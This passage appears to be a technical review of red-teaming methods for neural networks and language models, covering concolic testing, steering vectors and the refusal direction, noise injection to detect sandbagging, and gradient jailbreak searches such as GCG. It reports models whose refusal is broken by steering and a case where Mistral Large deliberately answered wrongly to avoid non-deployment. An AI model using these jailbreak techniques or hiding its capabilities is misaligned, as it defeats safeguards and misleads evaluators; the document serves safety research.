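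This is less direct than the ReLU example, where the solver's constraints included the failure. The constraints here specify only which attention score is largest, not the class. Subtracting the largest score doesn't change softmax's result, so the branch doesn't switch the network to a new formula as a ReLU does. The solver produces an input with a different attention pattern, and the tester must run the model to see whether the answer has changed.

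A single run can produce many such branches, so Hong and colleagues rank them by influence. They use SHAP, a method that estimates how much each neuron contributes to the output by comparing its activation with activations from other images. The influence s of a branch is the average over the neurons linked to it. Long path conditions take longer to solve, so the priority also includes the length L of the path:

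priority = (1 − α) · log₁₀(s) − α · log₁₀(L + 1)

Suppose one branch has an influence of 0.1 and a path of 999 conditions, and another has an influence of 0.01 and a path of 99 conditions. With α = 0, only influence counts, so the first branch ranks higher, with a score of −1 compared with −2. With α = 0.6, the second branch ranks higher because its path is shorter, with a score of −2.0 compared with −2.2.

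The experiment tested PyCT on five CIFAR-10 image classifiers, with 100 images for each. PyCT could change only one of the 3,072 numbers in an image, and it succeeded if the predicted class changed. The baseline was differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate changes and combines the better ones, using only the model's outputs. Both methods had 900 seconds per image.

| Model | Parameters | Differential evolution | PyCT |
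|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer | 395,609 | 4% | 46% |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 396,769 | 8% | 54% |
| Transformer, 8 blocks | 108,262 | 9% | 40% |
| ResNet18 | 11.2 million | 21% | 85% |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10 version) | 15.0 million | 33% | 75% |
| All 500 cases | | 15% | 60% |

PyCT succeeded on 236 images where the baseline failed, and the reverse happened on only 11. The difference is far too large to be chance, but the baseline was weak. Its success rate levelled off before time ran out, and Hong and colleagues suggest it may have reached its query limit or stopped making progress. It also had no access to the model's internals, while PyCT worked on a number that SHAP had selected.

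With only one number free to vary, a simpler search would have been to try every value. A colour value in an ordinary image file has 256 possible settings, so this would take 256 runs of the model and no solver. The closest comparison in the study gave random values to a pixel that SHAP had selected, which changed the class in 1% to 5% of 100 tests. Choosing the right pixel therefore isn't enough, but the study doesn't compare PyCT with a full sweep. It doesn't include a gradient attack as a baseline either, although the tester already used gradients to estimate SHAP values.

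A second experiment, on the two-layer transformer with a longer limit of 1,800 seconds, isolated the effect of the ranking. When PyCT solved branches in the order it found them, it succeeded on 56 of 100 images, with a median time of 467.7 seconds. With the combined ranking at α = 0.6, it succeeded on 60, and the median fell to 230.1 seconds. The results for other values of α suggest that the improvement came from something other than internal influence.

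| Order of branches | Successes out of 100 | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Order of discovery | 56 | 467.7 s |
| Influence only (α = 0) | 40 | 1,800.1 s |
| Influence and path length (α = 0.6) | 60 | 230.1 s |
| Path length only (α = 1) | 60 | 238.5 s |

Ranking by influence alone did worse than no ranking, because the most influential branches often came at the end of long paths. Ranking by path length alone found as many failures as the combined score and took only 8.4 seconds longer. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from solving short constraints first, which doesn't require measuring influence. The times leave out the SHAP calculation, which Hong and colleagues did not log. If that calculation took more than about 8 seconds per image, the influence score made the search slower overall. Hong and colleagues also chose α = 0.6 after trying several values on the same 100 images,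 which could account for a difference this small.

### Obstacles to solving for prompts

Language models are harder to analyse than small image classifiers, most obviously because they are larger. Many current models have billions of parameters, and attention adds work as prompts get longer. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, finding the largest score in every row takes about 500,000 comparisons per attention head. When Zhang and colleagues moved up to a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, analysing attention in the second layer alone took about 45 minutes per prompt.

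Prompts also consist of discrete tokens. Suppose the toy ReLU network reads one token from a vocabulary of three, whose values are 0, 1.2 and 2.5. The solver's answer of 1.6 is not a token. Rounding it to the nearest token gives 1.2, where y is −0.6 and the network works correctly. The network fails on 2.5, but that token is on a path the solver hasn't tried. To get a valid token, the tester has to constrain x to the three values, which turns an easy linear problem into a choice among separate cases.

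The number of possible prompts also grows exponentially with their length, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier limited to querying the model may have to check all of them. A verifier that reads the weights might avoid some of this work, but the number of possible prompts stays the same. The practical alternative is to check only prompts that follow a compact rule, such as "Is a ___ a fruit?" with a fixed list of words for the blank. This makes proof more feasible but excludes the unexpected prompts that a red team hopes to find.

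The safeNLP benchmark works with sentence vectors instead of tokens. It uses a separate language model to turn sentences and their paraphrases into vectors, then defines a box around each group of vectors. The verifier checks whether a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. It does not analyse the language model, and a counterexample is a vector that may not correspond to any sentence.

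Each token in a reply adds constraints to the path condition, because it has to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a 100-token reply adds about 5 million comparisons. These comparisons describe one exact reply, but a tester would usually count many wordings as the same failure. If the model samples tokens at random, a single prompt can also lead to many paths.

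Finally, a solver can only search for failures that the tester can write as a formula, such as y > 0 or a change of class, and no formula defines a harmful or dishonest reply. The tester could add a second network to judge the output. In VNN-COMP's image-generator benchmark, one network draws a car at a requested distance, another estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate agrees with the request. But a counterexample could then be an accurate picture whose distance the second network misjudged. With a language model as the judge, a solver would be just as likely to exploit the judge's mistakes as to find real failures, and it would have to analyse two large networks instead of one.

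A target inside the model is easier to write down. For example, the tester could require a prompt's projection onto the refusal direction, r·h, to stay below some value during prefill. This is a single inequality that doesn't involve generated text or a judge. The solver would still have to handle attention, softmax and discrete tokens, and the tester would still have to run the model to find out whether the prompt causes a failure.

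## Perturbing internal states: steering vectors and noise

Fuzzers and solvers change a network's input, which changes its activations. A tester with white-box access can also change the activations directly. Software engineers do something similar in fault injection, where they flip bits in memory or force a function to return an error, then check whether the program handles the fault. With a language model, the tester adds a vector to the activations during a run and checks whether the model still behaves as intended.

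Perturbing internal states makes failures much easier to find, because the tester doesn't need an input that produces the faulty state. But the failures are harder to interpret, because ordinary users can't edit activations.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a vector that someone adds to a model's activations during a run in order to change its behaviour. The usual way to get one is to run the model on examples with and without some trait and subtract the averages:

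v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

The tester then replaces each activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

Suppose the activations at one layer of a cooking assistant have only two numbers. Two formal recipes produce activations of (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2). Two informal recipes produce (1, 2) and (3, 4), which average (2, 3). Subtracting the informal average from the formal one gives the steering vector for formality, (3, −1). If a new recipe has an activation of (2, 2), adding the steering vector multiplied by α = 0.5 gives (3.5, 1.5), and the recipe becomes more formal.

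Suppose the assistant adds an allergy warning whenever the second number is above 1.8. Steering removes the warning that the original recipe had, because the formality vector has a small component that points away from the warning direction, (0, 1). The cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, is −1/√10, or about −0.32. If the tester removes that component, the vector becomes (3, 0), which still makes the recipe formal but leaves the warning in place.

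### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, and refusal in each seemed to depend on a single direction in the model's activations. They computed this direction as the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests. When they removed it, the model complied with most harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones.

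*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) cites two later studies, by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) and Pan and colleagues (2025), which concluded that several directions control refusal. This is compatible with the original experiments, because removing one direction can stop a model from refusing even if refusal also depends on others.

A weak refusal signal is therefore still a useful warning for a red team, but a strong signal along the original direction doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse.

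### Random directions and harmless features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested whether steering can break refusal even when nobody designed the vector to do so. They gave Llama, Qwen and Falcon models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. Without steering, the models complied with none of them.

Steering in random directions raised the compliance rate to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. The first version of the paper (Korznikov et al., September 2025) gave the range as 2% to 27%, so the upper end is uncertain. In a test of 1,000 random directions on all 100 requests, the average compliance rate was 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B.

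The model still seems to be working when these failures occur. At the strength used in this test, the Llama model's score on a general knowledge benchmark fell by less than one percentage point. A second language model judged the replies and counted incoherent ones as safe. People checked 100 replies that it had marked as harmful and agreed with 94 of the verdicts.

SAE features, a common source of steering vectors, were about as likely to break refusal as random directions. On a single request, under matched conditions, they raised compliance by one to four percentage points more than random directions did. Across all 100 requests, though, the average for SAE features on Llama-3.1-8B was also 4.6%. At least five requests succeeded with 353 of the 1,000 SAE features and with 387 of the 1,000 random directions. (A caption in the paper gives the SAE figure as 668, which would reverse that comparison.)

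The most effective feature worked on 35 of the 100 requests. Its label was about modal verbs, such as "might" and "could", so a tester reviewing the labels would have had no reason to suspect it. Success on one category of request was also a poor predictor of success on another. A developer therefore can't show that a steering vector is safe by trying it on a few harmful requests.

### Steering that developers might deploy

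Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, studied two steering vectors that a developer might use to improve a product. One made models less likely to refuse harmless requests, and the other made them more likely to reply in JSON, a standard data format. The experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it.

Both vectors had their intended effects. For example, the compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1% on Gemma, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON replies from 61% to 74% on Llama-2. But both also made the models less safe. On 400 undisguised harmful requests, the compliance vector raised the attack success rate from 2% to 38.5% on Llama-3, and the JSON vector raised it from 0% to 11.5% on Llama-2.

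Unsurprisingly, a vector for compliance also increases compliance with harmful requests. The JSON result is more interesting because the format of a reply has nothing to do with whether the request is harmful. However, Korznikov and colleagues got rates of up to 13% from random directions on other models, so a rise of 11.5 points could be the effect of any sufficiently large change. A random vector of the same length would be a useful control.

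Steering also made automated jailbreak attacks more successful. One attack on Llama-2 succeeded on 77% of requests without steering, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Another attack's success rate rose from 10% to 14% with the JSON vector and 20% with the compliance vector, but that test had only 50 requests, so the increases are two and five extra successes.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that steering matters most at the start of a reply. The difference between the steered and unsteered models' token probabilities was largest for the first few tokens and then levelled off. A reply that opens with "I'm sorry" usually continues as a refusal, whereas one that opens with a curly bracket has skipped the apology and tends to continue without one. This would explain how a formatting vector can weaken refusal without removing anything the model learned about harm.

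Steering can also spread a problem from one domain to others. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code and used the change in its activations as a steering vector for the original model. The steered model gave harmful replies in all 16 categories they tested, most of which had nothing to do with code. The rate of harmful replies rose with steering strength, then fell as the replies became incoherent. A tester who tried only one strength could therefore miss a failure because the steering was too weak or too strong.

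### How much the refusal direction explains

Li and colleagues tested whether steering weakens safety because it interferes with the refusal direction. They made steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and openness, then measured each vector's overlap with the refusal direction in six models. Under simple jailbreak attacks, some vectors raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points and others lowered it by up to 50. Without an attack, the changes were usually below 15 points.

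The vectors that raised the rate generally pointed away from the refusal direction, and those that lowered the rate pointed towards it. In the table, a correlation near −1 means overlap with the refusal direction almost perfectly predicted how much a vector lowered an attack's success rate. The last column comes from a separate experiment that removed each vector's component along the refusal direction, as in the recipe example.

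| Model | Correlation between overlap and attack success | Reduction in steering's effect after removing the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.15 | 11% |
| Llama-2 7B | −0.93 | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | −0.93 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.92 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −0.95 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.94 | 19% |

In five of the six models, overlap predicted the effect very well, but removing it left at least three-quarters of the effect. If the overlap caused most of the change in safety, removing it should have made a much larger difference. Li and colleagues suggest that the vectors may also interfere with other refusal directions, or that later layers may recreate the removed component. The reported statistics also imply that the correlations rest on only about nine vectors per model.

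Korznikov and colleagues found that steering can break refusal even when the steering vector barely overlaps with the refusal direction. The 30 SAE features that broke refusal most often had an average cosine of 0.027 with that direction. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, like Llama-3.1-8B's, typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so these features were nearly unrelated to the refusal direction. Overlap may explain why some trait vectors are more harmful than others, but a search limited to the refusal direction would miss many failures.

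*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a more general repair, which uses optimisation to find and remove the component of a steering vector that damages safety, whether or not that component matches a known refusal direction. The component contributed little to the vector's intended effect, so most of the benefit remains.

Vectors that strengthen refusal have a drawback too. When Li and colleagues steered Qwen models with a vector pointing towards the refusal direction, the models also refused more harmless requests. A test that counted only harmful replies would have shown only an improvement.

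### Random noise and deliberate underperformance

Some researchers use the word "fuzzing" for adding random noise to a model's activations or weights. An ordinary fuzzer changes the input instead. They hope the noise will disrupt a behaviour the model uses to hide something while leaving its other abilities mostly intact.

A model might hide how capable it is by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. A sandbagging model has the skill to answer correctly, plus a mechanism that makes it answer badly. If noise disrupts that mechanism before it disrupts the skill, the model's score goes up, whereas an honest model's score should stay the same or fall.

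Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested this by adding noise of increasing strength to models' weights. They instructed some models to answer badly. Others were password-locked, meaning they had been trained to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. For each model, they divided the best score under noise by the score without it. Among the models instructed to answer badly, scores rose significantly in all 17 pairings of model and benchmark that they counted.

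Many of the benchmarks were multiple choice, which makes some of these gains hard to interpret. Suppose a model deliberately gets 90% of four-option questions wrong. Noise that makes it guess at random would raise its score from 10% to 25%, a 2.5-fold increase, without revealing any skill. The results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with open-ended answers, are better evidence because random guesses would almost never be right.

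| Model | Reason for low score | Ratio when trying to do well | Ratio when underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Instructions | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Mistral 7B | Instructions | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | Missing password | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large | Note about deployment | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The ratios for models that were trying to do well are sometimes slightly above 1, probably because each is the best of many noisy runs. The gains for underperforming models are much larger, although the DeepSeek figure is imprecise (standard error 1.67).

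Mistral Large is the most realistic case. It was told to do as well as possible, but while looking for the test it found a note saying that a model that scored too high in maths would not be deployed. It then solved two-thirds of 30 problems and sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was answering wrongly to stay below the limit. Two noisy versions solved all 30 and made no such comments. If each answer still had a two-thirds chance of being right, the chance of solving all 30 would be about one in 190,000, so luck is an unlikely explanation even after many attempts.

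Tice and colleagues point out that this is a single case, and that noise may work less well on harder tasks because it could destroy the skill before it disrupts the sandbagging. Noise still offers a simple test oracle for sandbagging, because the benchmark has an answer key and a substantial rise in score under noise is suspicious in itself.

### Noise and hidden information

In 2025, Fabien Roger, a co-author of that study, added noise to the activations instead of the weights and got mixed results. The noise made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reveal some hidden information more often. In one test, the examples in the prompt marked the correct answers with a square. When the square marked a wrong answer, the model chose it and usually gave some other reason for its choice. Noise made it mention the square more often. When Roger asked how Santa makes presents and gave the user's age as four, noise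 also made the model more likely to say that Santa is fictional.

Noise helped much less with a password-locked maths model. When the model always chose its most likely next token, noise didn't improve its answers. When it sampled tokens instead, the best of 100 noise vectors gave only a small improvement. Roger also tried training the model on the successful answers that noise produced, but this never really helped.

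Roger argues that even a very low success rate can be useful if the tester can check the answers. Suppose noise makes a model reveal a file's password once in 10,000 replies. The tester can try every candidate and ignore the 9,999 failures. This doesn't work for a question such as "Do you have a hidden goal?", because noise may also make a model report goals it doesn't have.

Samuel Marks described a test of this harder kind on a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and conceal it. At the best noise strength they tried, the model revealed the goal in about 0.7% of its replies to questions about its behaviour, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% without noise. If the rate without noise is taken as 0.15%, the chance of at least one disclosure in 100 replies rises from roughly 14% to 50%. But an auditor who doesn't already know the goal would still have to recognise a true disclosure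 among the 100 replies.

Marks considered the increase small but warned against giving up on noise because of it. The model had been trained specifically not to reveal the goal, so its concealment may have been more like a reflex than a plan. Marks compared noise to alcohol, which impairs people's ability to carry out complicated plans more than their reflexes. Noise might therefore work better on a model that has to reason about what to hide. The Mistral Large result fits this idea, since that model explained its wrong answers in its reasoning.

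Models may also be able to detect the noise. In *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the activations for one of two sentences and asked the model which one it was. When the disturbance was strong enough, all four models tested (8 to 32 billion parameters) identified the sentence at least about 80% of the time, and the two Qwen models reached 100%. Over a range of detectable strengths, the models still answered simple questions about the two sentences correctly at least 95% of the time, so the disturbance wasn't just making them pick the disturbed sentence whatever the question.

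Identifying the type of disturbance was much harder for models. Only Qwen3-32B showed signs of doing so without examples. When it had to choose between "masking" (setting random activations to zero) and "jitter" (adding noise), it correctly chose jitter up to 89.6% of the time.

A model that can detect added noise could in principle behave differently during a test that uses it. Fornasiere and colleagues raise this possibility for noise and other disturbances that developers use in training or testing, but their experiment doesn't show it happening. They also disturbed only one of two sentences, so the model could compare them. Noise throughout the weights, as in the sandbagging study, allows no such comparison and may be harder to detect.

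### Searching for vectors that change behaviour

Most random directions have little effect on a model's behaviour, so testing them one at a time wastes computation. MELBO, short for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors", looks for directions with large effects. Andrew Mack and Alexander Turner introduced it in 2024. It adds a vector θ at an early layer and uses gradients to maximise the resulting change at a later one:

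maximise the average of ‖h_late(x, θ) − h_late(x, 0)‖ over prompts x, subject to ‖θ‖ = R

where R is a fixed length. The search then repeats, looking for vectors at right angles to those it has already found.

Suppose a toy network's early layer holds two numbers, (a, b), and its later layer computes (10a, b). A push of length 1 changes the later layer by 10 along a but only by 1 along b, so MELBO would choose a. This choice doesn't depend on what a represents, so the tester doesn't need examples of the behaviour they hope to find. The tester reads the steered replies afterwards to see what each vector does.

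Like TensorFuzz, MELBO treats a large internal change as worth investigating, but it finds one by following a gradient instead of relying on random mutations. As with novelty signals in general, its weakness is that a large change inside the model can have an uninteresting effect, such as switching the reply to another language.

In Roger's experiments, MELBO vectors brought out hidden answers more efficiently than random noise, not counting the work of finding the vectors. One of MELBO's developers reported a vector that raised a password-locked model's score on a set of maths problems from 3% to 23%. Random noise had barely helped on a similar task. Roger still considered the overall results lukewarm, because these methods rarely recovered a hidden behaviour completely, and long, complex behaviours were the hardest to bring out.

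### States that no prompt can reach

The main objection to all these methods is that steering may put a model into a state that no prompt can produce. Suppose a program squares a number, stores the result and later takes its square root. Overwriting the stored value with −1 will make the program fail, but an attacker who can only choose the input cannot cause this failure, because no real number has a negative square.

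There are far more possible activations than short prompts. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, each token starts as a vector of 512 numbers. With 16 bits per number, there are 2⁸¹⁹² possible vectors, but the vocabulary has only 50,304 tokens, or about 2¹⁵·⁶. Later layers combine information from the whole prompt, so more states are possible there, but there are only about 2³¹² possible 20-token prompts, so they can produce almost none of the possible states. However, a prompt only has to come close enough to a steered state to cause the same behaviour.

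In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, Fort (2025) compared how much control an attacker gains by editing activations and by replacing input tokens. The attacker's goal was to make a model continue a text with an exact sequence of random tokens. On Pythia-70M, controlling the activations of a single input token let an attacker dictate about 24 output tokens. An attacker who could only replace input tokens needed to control about eight of them to dictate one output token. Editing activations therefore gave about 200 times as much control per input token.

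Most of the difference comes from how much information the attacker controls. One token's activations contain 8,192 bits, while the choice of a token contains fewer than 16. Token replacement was about 2.6 times as efficient per bit, perhaps because the model was trained on real tokens rather than arbitrary vectors.

The experiment shows that the success of an activation attack is a poor predictor of how easy a prompt attack will be. But it doesn't measure reachability, because Fort didn't check whether any prompt could reproduce the states that the activation attacks created. Making a model output random text word for word is also much harder than getting it to comply with a request, which it can do in many different wordings. The search for tokens was greedy, choosing one token at a time, so a better search might have narrowed the gap between token attacks and activation attacks.

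Other evidence is indirect. Xiong and colleagues plotted the activations of harmful requests before and after steering. About 61% of the requests moved into the region that harmless requests occupy with the compliance vector, and about 58% did with the JSON vector. This could mean that steering moves a harmful request into a state much like those that ordinary prompts produce. But the plot reduced thousands of dimensions to two, and points that look close together there can be far apart in the full space. Xiong and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Ghandeharioun and colleagues in which steering a model towards a persona brought out harmful behaviour more effectively than prompting did. Prompts may be unable to move the model as far in that direction, or the researchers may not have found the best prompts.

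To measure this directly, researchers could take a set of steered failures, search for prompts that produce similar activations, and record how often the search succeeds and how often the failure still occurs with those prompts. The steering studies above don't report these rates, so the share of their failures that a user could trigger is unknown.

A perturbed state can show that a safety margin is thin even if no prompt produces that state. Suppose a model refuses whenever w·h is above a threshold, for a unit vector w, and a harmful request exceeds the threshold by 0.2. Moving h by just over 0.2 in the direction opposite to w stops the refusal. Because this change is so small, a slightly different prompt might have the same effect.

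Random pushes are less informative about this margin. In 4,096 dimensions, a random push changes w·h by only about 1/64 of its length, so it would typically have to be about 13 units long to cross a gap of 0.2, and half of random pushes would go the wrong way. The random pushes in *The Rogue Scalpel* were long compared with the activations, so the failures they caused show that refusal isn't robust to large disturbances, not that a failing prompt is nearby. The length of the shortest push that causes a failure would be a better guide to how near such a prompt is.

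For some models, it doesn't matter whether a prompt could cause the same failure as steering. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can edit its activations, so they can reproduce failures found by steering. Some companies also offer steering as a service. Korznikov and colleagues used one such public interface to get harmful replies from Llama-3.1-8B, steering with a brand-identity feature at its default settings. Fort notes that systems that combine text with images, and some that retrieve documents, insert vectors directly among the text activations, which an attacker could exploit. If a developer steers a model before release, as in *Steering Externalities*, every user's prompt runs on the altered model.

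For a closed model that accepts only text and runs without steering, a failure caused by steering is better treated as a lead. The tester can search for prompts that produce the same internal state to see whether users are at risk. Until that search succeeds, the failure shouldn't count towards the model's attack success rate for prompts.

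## Using gradients to find inputs that reach a chosen internal state

To find out whether a prompt can cause the same failure as steering, a tester has to search for one. Current language models are far too large for a solver to handle, but gradient search is an approximate substitute. It estimates how each token change would affect a score, then runs the model on the most promising changes to measure their actual effect. The score can measure the model's output, such as the probability of a particular reply, or an internal state, such as the projection onto a direction.

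### Estimating the effect of a token swap

Suppose a classifier gives film reviews a sentiment score, and a tester wants to lower the score of one review by changing a single token. Each token is a vector of two numbers. The current token is e = (1, 0), and a backward pass gives the gradient of the score at that token, g = (0.5, −1). If the tester replaces e with another token e′, then

estimated change = g · (e′ − e)

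The vocabulary offers two replacements:

- (0, 1) differs from the current token by (−1, 1), so the estimated change is −0.5 − 1 = −1.5.
- (−1, 0) differs from it by (−2, 0), so the estimated change is −1.0.

The estimate favours (0, 1), but it can be wrong because the gradient gives the slope only at the current token, and a swap moves away from that point. Suppose the true score of a token (a, b) is 0.5a − b + 2b², which has the right gradient at (1, 0) and a value of 0.5 there. Swapping to (−1, 0) lowers the score to −0.5, a fall of exactly 1.0, as predicted. Swapping to (0, 1) raises the score from 0.5 to 1, even though that swap had the better estimate. Increasing b from 0 lowers the score only until b reaches 0.25, and no token lies there.

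The tester therefore uses the estimates only to make a shortlist, and runs the classifier on each candidate before choosing. This still saves a lot of work. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token text allows about a million single swaps. One forward pass and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all of them, and the tester might then run the classifier on only the few hundred with the best estimates. After making the best swap, the tester calculates a new gradient and repeats the process.

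### From HotFlip to GCG

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to attack a classifier that reads news stories one character at a time and sorts them into four subjects. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P moved a story about Soweto's 100th birthday from World (57% confidence) to Science and Technology (95%). On more than 90% of stories, HotFlip made the classifier choose a wrong subject with at least 90% confidence. It did better than a baseline that tried random characters.

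HotFlip's examples were also more useful for repairing the classifier. Training on them cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 69%, while training on random character changes cut it only to 96%.

Whole words were harder to change, because replacing "good" with "bad" also changes the right answer. When Ebrahimi and colleagues required replacements to be close in meaning, they found failures for only 2% of the film reviews a sentiment classifier had labelled correctly. One failure came from replacing "nice" with "wonderful" in a very negative review.

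*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) applied the idea to chat models with a method called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG adds a string of tokens to a request and adjusts it until the model is likely to begin its reply with agreement. It tests replacement tokens at many positions in each step, whereas an earlier method, AutoPrompt, chooses one position in advance and tests replacements only there. The table compares the two methods when both use the same number of model runs per step.

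| Goal | Model | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact target text | Vicuna 7B | 25% | 88% |
| Exact target text | Llama-2 7B Chat | 3% | 57% |
| Compliance with one request | Vicuna 7B | 95% | 99% |
| Compliance with one request | Llama-2 7B Chat | 45% | 56% |

The search method mattered much more when the goal was an exact text. Two other methods, which used continuous approximations of tokens, never produced the exact text on either model. This is consistent with the toy example, where the lowest score lay between tokens.

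### Changing the target

GCG targets a particular opening for the response, although a model can comply with many other wordings. Calculating the probability of that opening also requires running the whole model. An internal target doesn't specify any wording, and if it is in an early or middle layer, each run can stop at that layer.

Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, built an internal target from 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. They recorded the final layer's activations at the end of each request and used PCA to reduce them to two numbers. The "acceptance direction" d points from the centre of the harmful group to the centre of the harmless group. If z(x) is the pair of numbers for prompt x, and x₀ is the original request, the search maximises

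progress = (z(x) − z(x₀)) · d

This resembles moving against the refusal direction, although Lin and colleagues derived their direction separately. They put the new target into GCG and tested both versions on 520 requests.

| Model | GCG, output target | GCG, internal target |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 41% | 69% |
| Llama-2 13B | 26% | 62% |
| Llama-3 8B | 57% | 74% |
| Vicuna 7B | 99.6% | 98.8% |
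| Gemma 7B | 62% | 81% |

The internal target did much better than ordinary GCG on four of the five models, with a limit of 300 steps per request instead of 500. Lin and colleagues don't report running times. Each run used the whole model because the target was in the final layer, so any time saved would have to come from taking fewer steps.

Both versions also checked the model's replies during the search and stopped at the first success. This feedback can matter as much as the target. In a smaller test of ordinary GCG on Llama-3, the success rate was 60% with early stopping and 10% without it.

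The result for Gemma is harder to explain. The difference between harmful and harmless requests accounted for only 8% of the variation in the model's activations, yet moving prompts along the acceptance direction raised the success rate by 18 points. A control that moves prompts along a random direction would show how much of the improvement depends on what the acceptance direction represents.

The internal target also helped much less in AutoDAN, the genetic algorithm used as a baseline for LeCov. Success rose by seven points on Llama-3, fell by 14 on Gemma and changed by less than two on the other models. Lin and colleagues suggest that AutoDAN succeeds mainly through random search, so changing its objective has little effect.

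In *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025) targeted several layers at once. At each chosen layer, they trained a probe, a linear classifier that uses activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then searched for added text that made the probes classify a harmful request as harmless. Another version targeted the refusal direction. Their baseline was nanoGCG, an improved form of GCG that targets the model's output.

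| Model | Success, probes | Success, refusal direction | Success, nanoGCG | Minutes, probes | Minutes, nanoGCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 91% | 95% | 81% | 0.1 | 35 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88% | 53% | 5% | 0.3 | 94 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 40% | 0% | 1 | 117 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 84% | 54% | 20% | 4 | 54 |

The nanoGCG figures are for single attempts. With ten attempts per request, nanoGCG's success rate on Gemma rose to 53%. Preparing the probes took about another 15 minutes, but only once per model.

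The probe search was 14 to 350 times as fast as nanoGCG, and stopping early explains only a small part of that speedup. Some searches used only a third of the model, which would make each run about three times as fast. The probe search also used much shorter added text and differed in other settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the internal target. Lin and colleagues' comparison is closer to a controlled test, and its gains are smaller. Neither study ran its search on a model with more than 13 billion parameters.

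### Text that imitates steering

Prompts found by a search that targets the refusal direction may be able to reproduce the effects of steering. When Winninger and colleagues compared the two on Llama 3.2 1B, successful prompts moved activations away from the refusal direction about as well as direct steering did. The prompts also kept activations away from it in layers that the search had not targeted, whereas steered activations drifted back towards refusal between interventions.

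The prompts did not reproduce the whole steered state. In a PCA plot, steered activations were separate from those of every kind of prompt, while activations from the successful prompts were close to those from ordinary requests and requests with random text added. The search matched steering along one direction and left most of the other dimensions unconstrained. This is encouraging for testers, because a prompt may not need to reproduce an unusual state in full to cause the same failure.

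Winninger and colleagues suggest that when a search gets stuck, the steered behaviour may be unnatural for the model. The search may also not have been good enough.

### When the internal score improves but the behaviour doesn't

An internal score is a proxy for failure, so a strong search can improve the score without making the model fail. In Lin and colleagues' tests on Llama-2 7B, the original requests were on average 85 units from the centre of the harmless group, measured along the acceptance direction. Successful prompts from ordinary GCG were 45.5 units away, but unsuccessful prompts from the internal search had moved even further towards acceptance, to 32.6 units away.

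Winninger and colleagues saw the same problem within a single search. Of 160 candidate texts for one request, 92 worked, but the one with the best internal score did not. A tester who kept only that candidate would have concluded that the search had failed.

One cause is that later layers can undo an early change. When Winninger and colleagues targeted only one early layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the probe there classified the requests as harmless, but later layers reversed the change and the model refused every time. Also targeting a late layer raised the success rate to 54%, and adding a middle layer to those two raised it to 100%.

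Another cause is that changing the subject is the easiest way to make a harmful request look harmless. In one of Lin and colleagues' failed cases, the model ignored the request and gave advice on improving estimation skills. In Winninger and colleagues' experiments, Llama models answered requests about explosives with cake recipes that promised an explosion of flavour. A judge has to check whether the reply addresses the original request, because a search for refusal words would count the recipe as a successful attack.

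A search can also succeed even when the choice of internal target contributes little. A version of Winninger and colleagues' search that targeted attention heads succeeded on 94% of requests to Qwen, but targeting random heads in the last layers worked about as well. On the other three models, the original version succeeded on only 14% to 34% of requests, even with several attempts.

These searches also often produce unnatural text. Lin and colleagues tried a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. It blocked 98 of 100 prompts from the internal search and cut successes from 75 to two. Paraphrasing the prompts cut successes to five. Short additions can be more readable, and Winninger and colleagues judged about 30% of their five-token additions interpretable. But most of these prompts will tell a red team little about what ordinary users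 might type.

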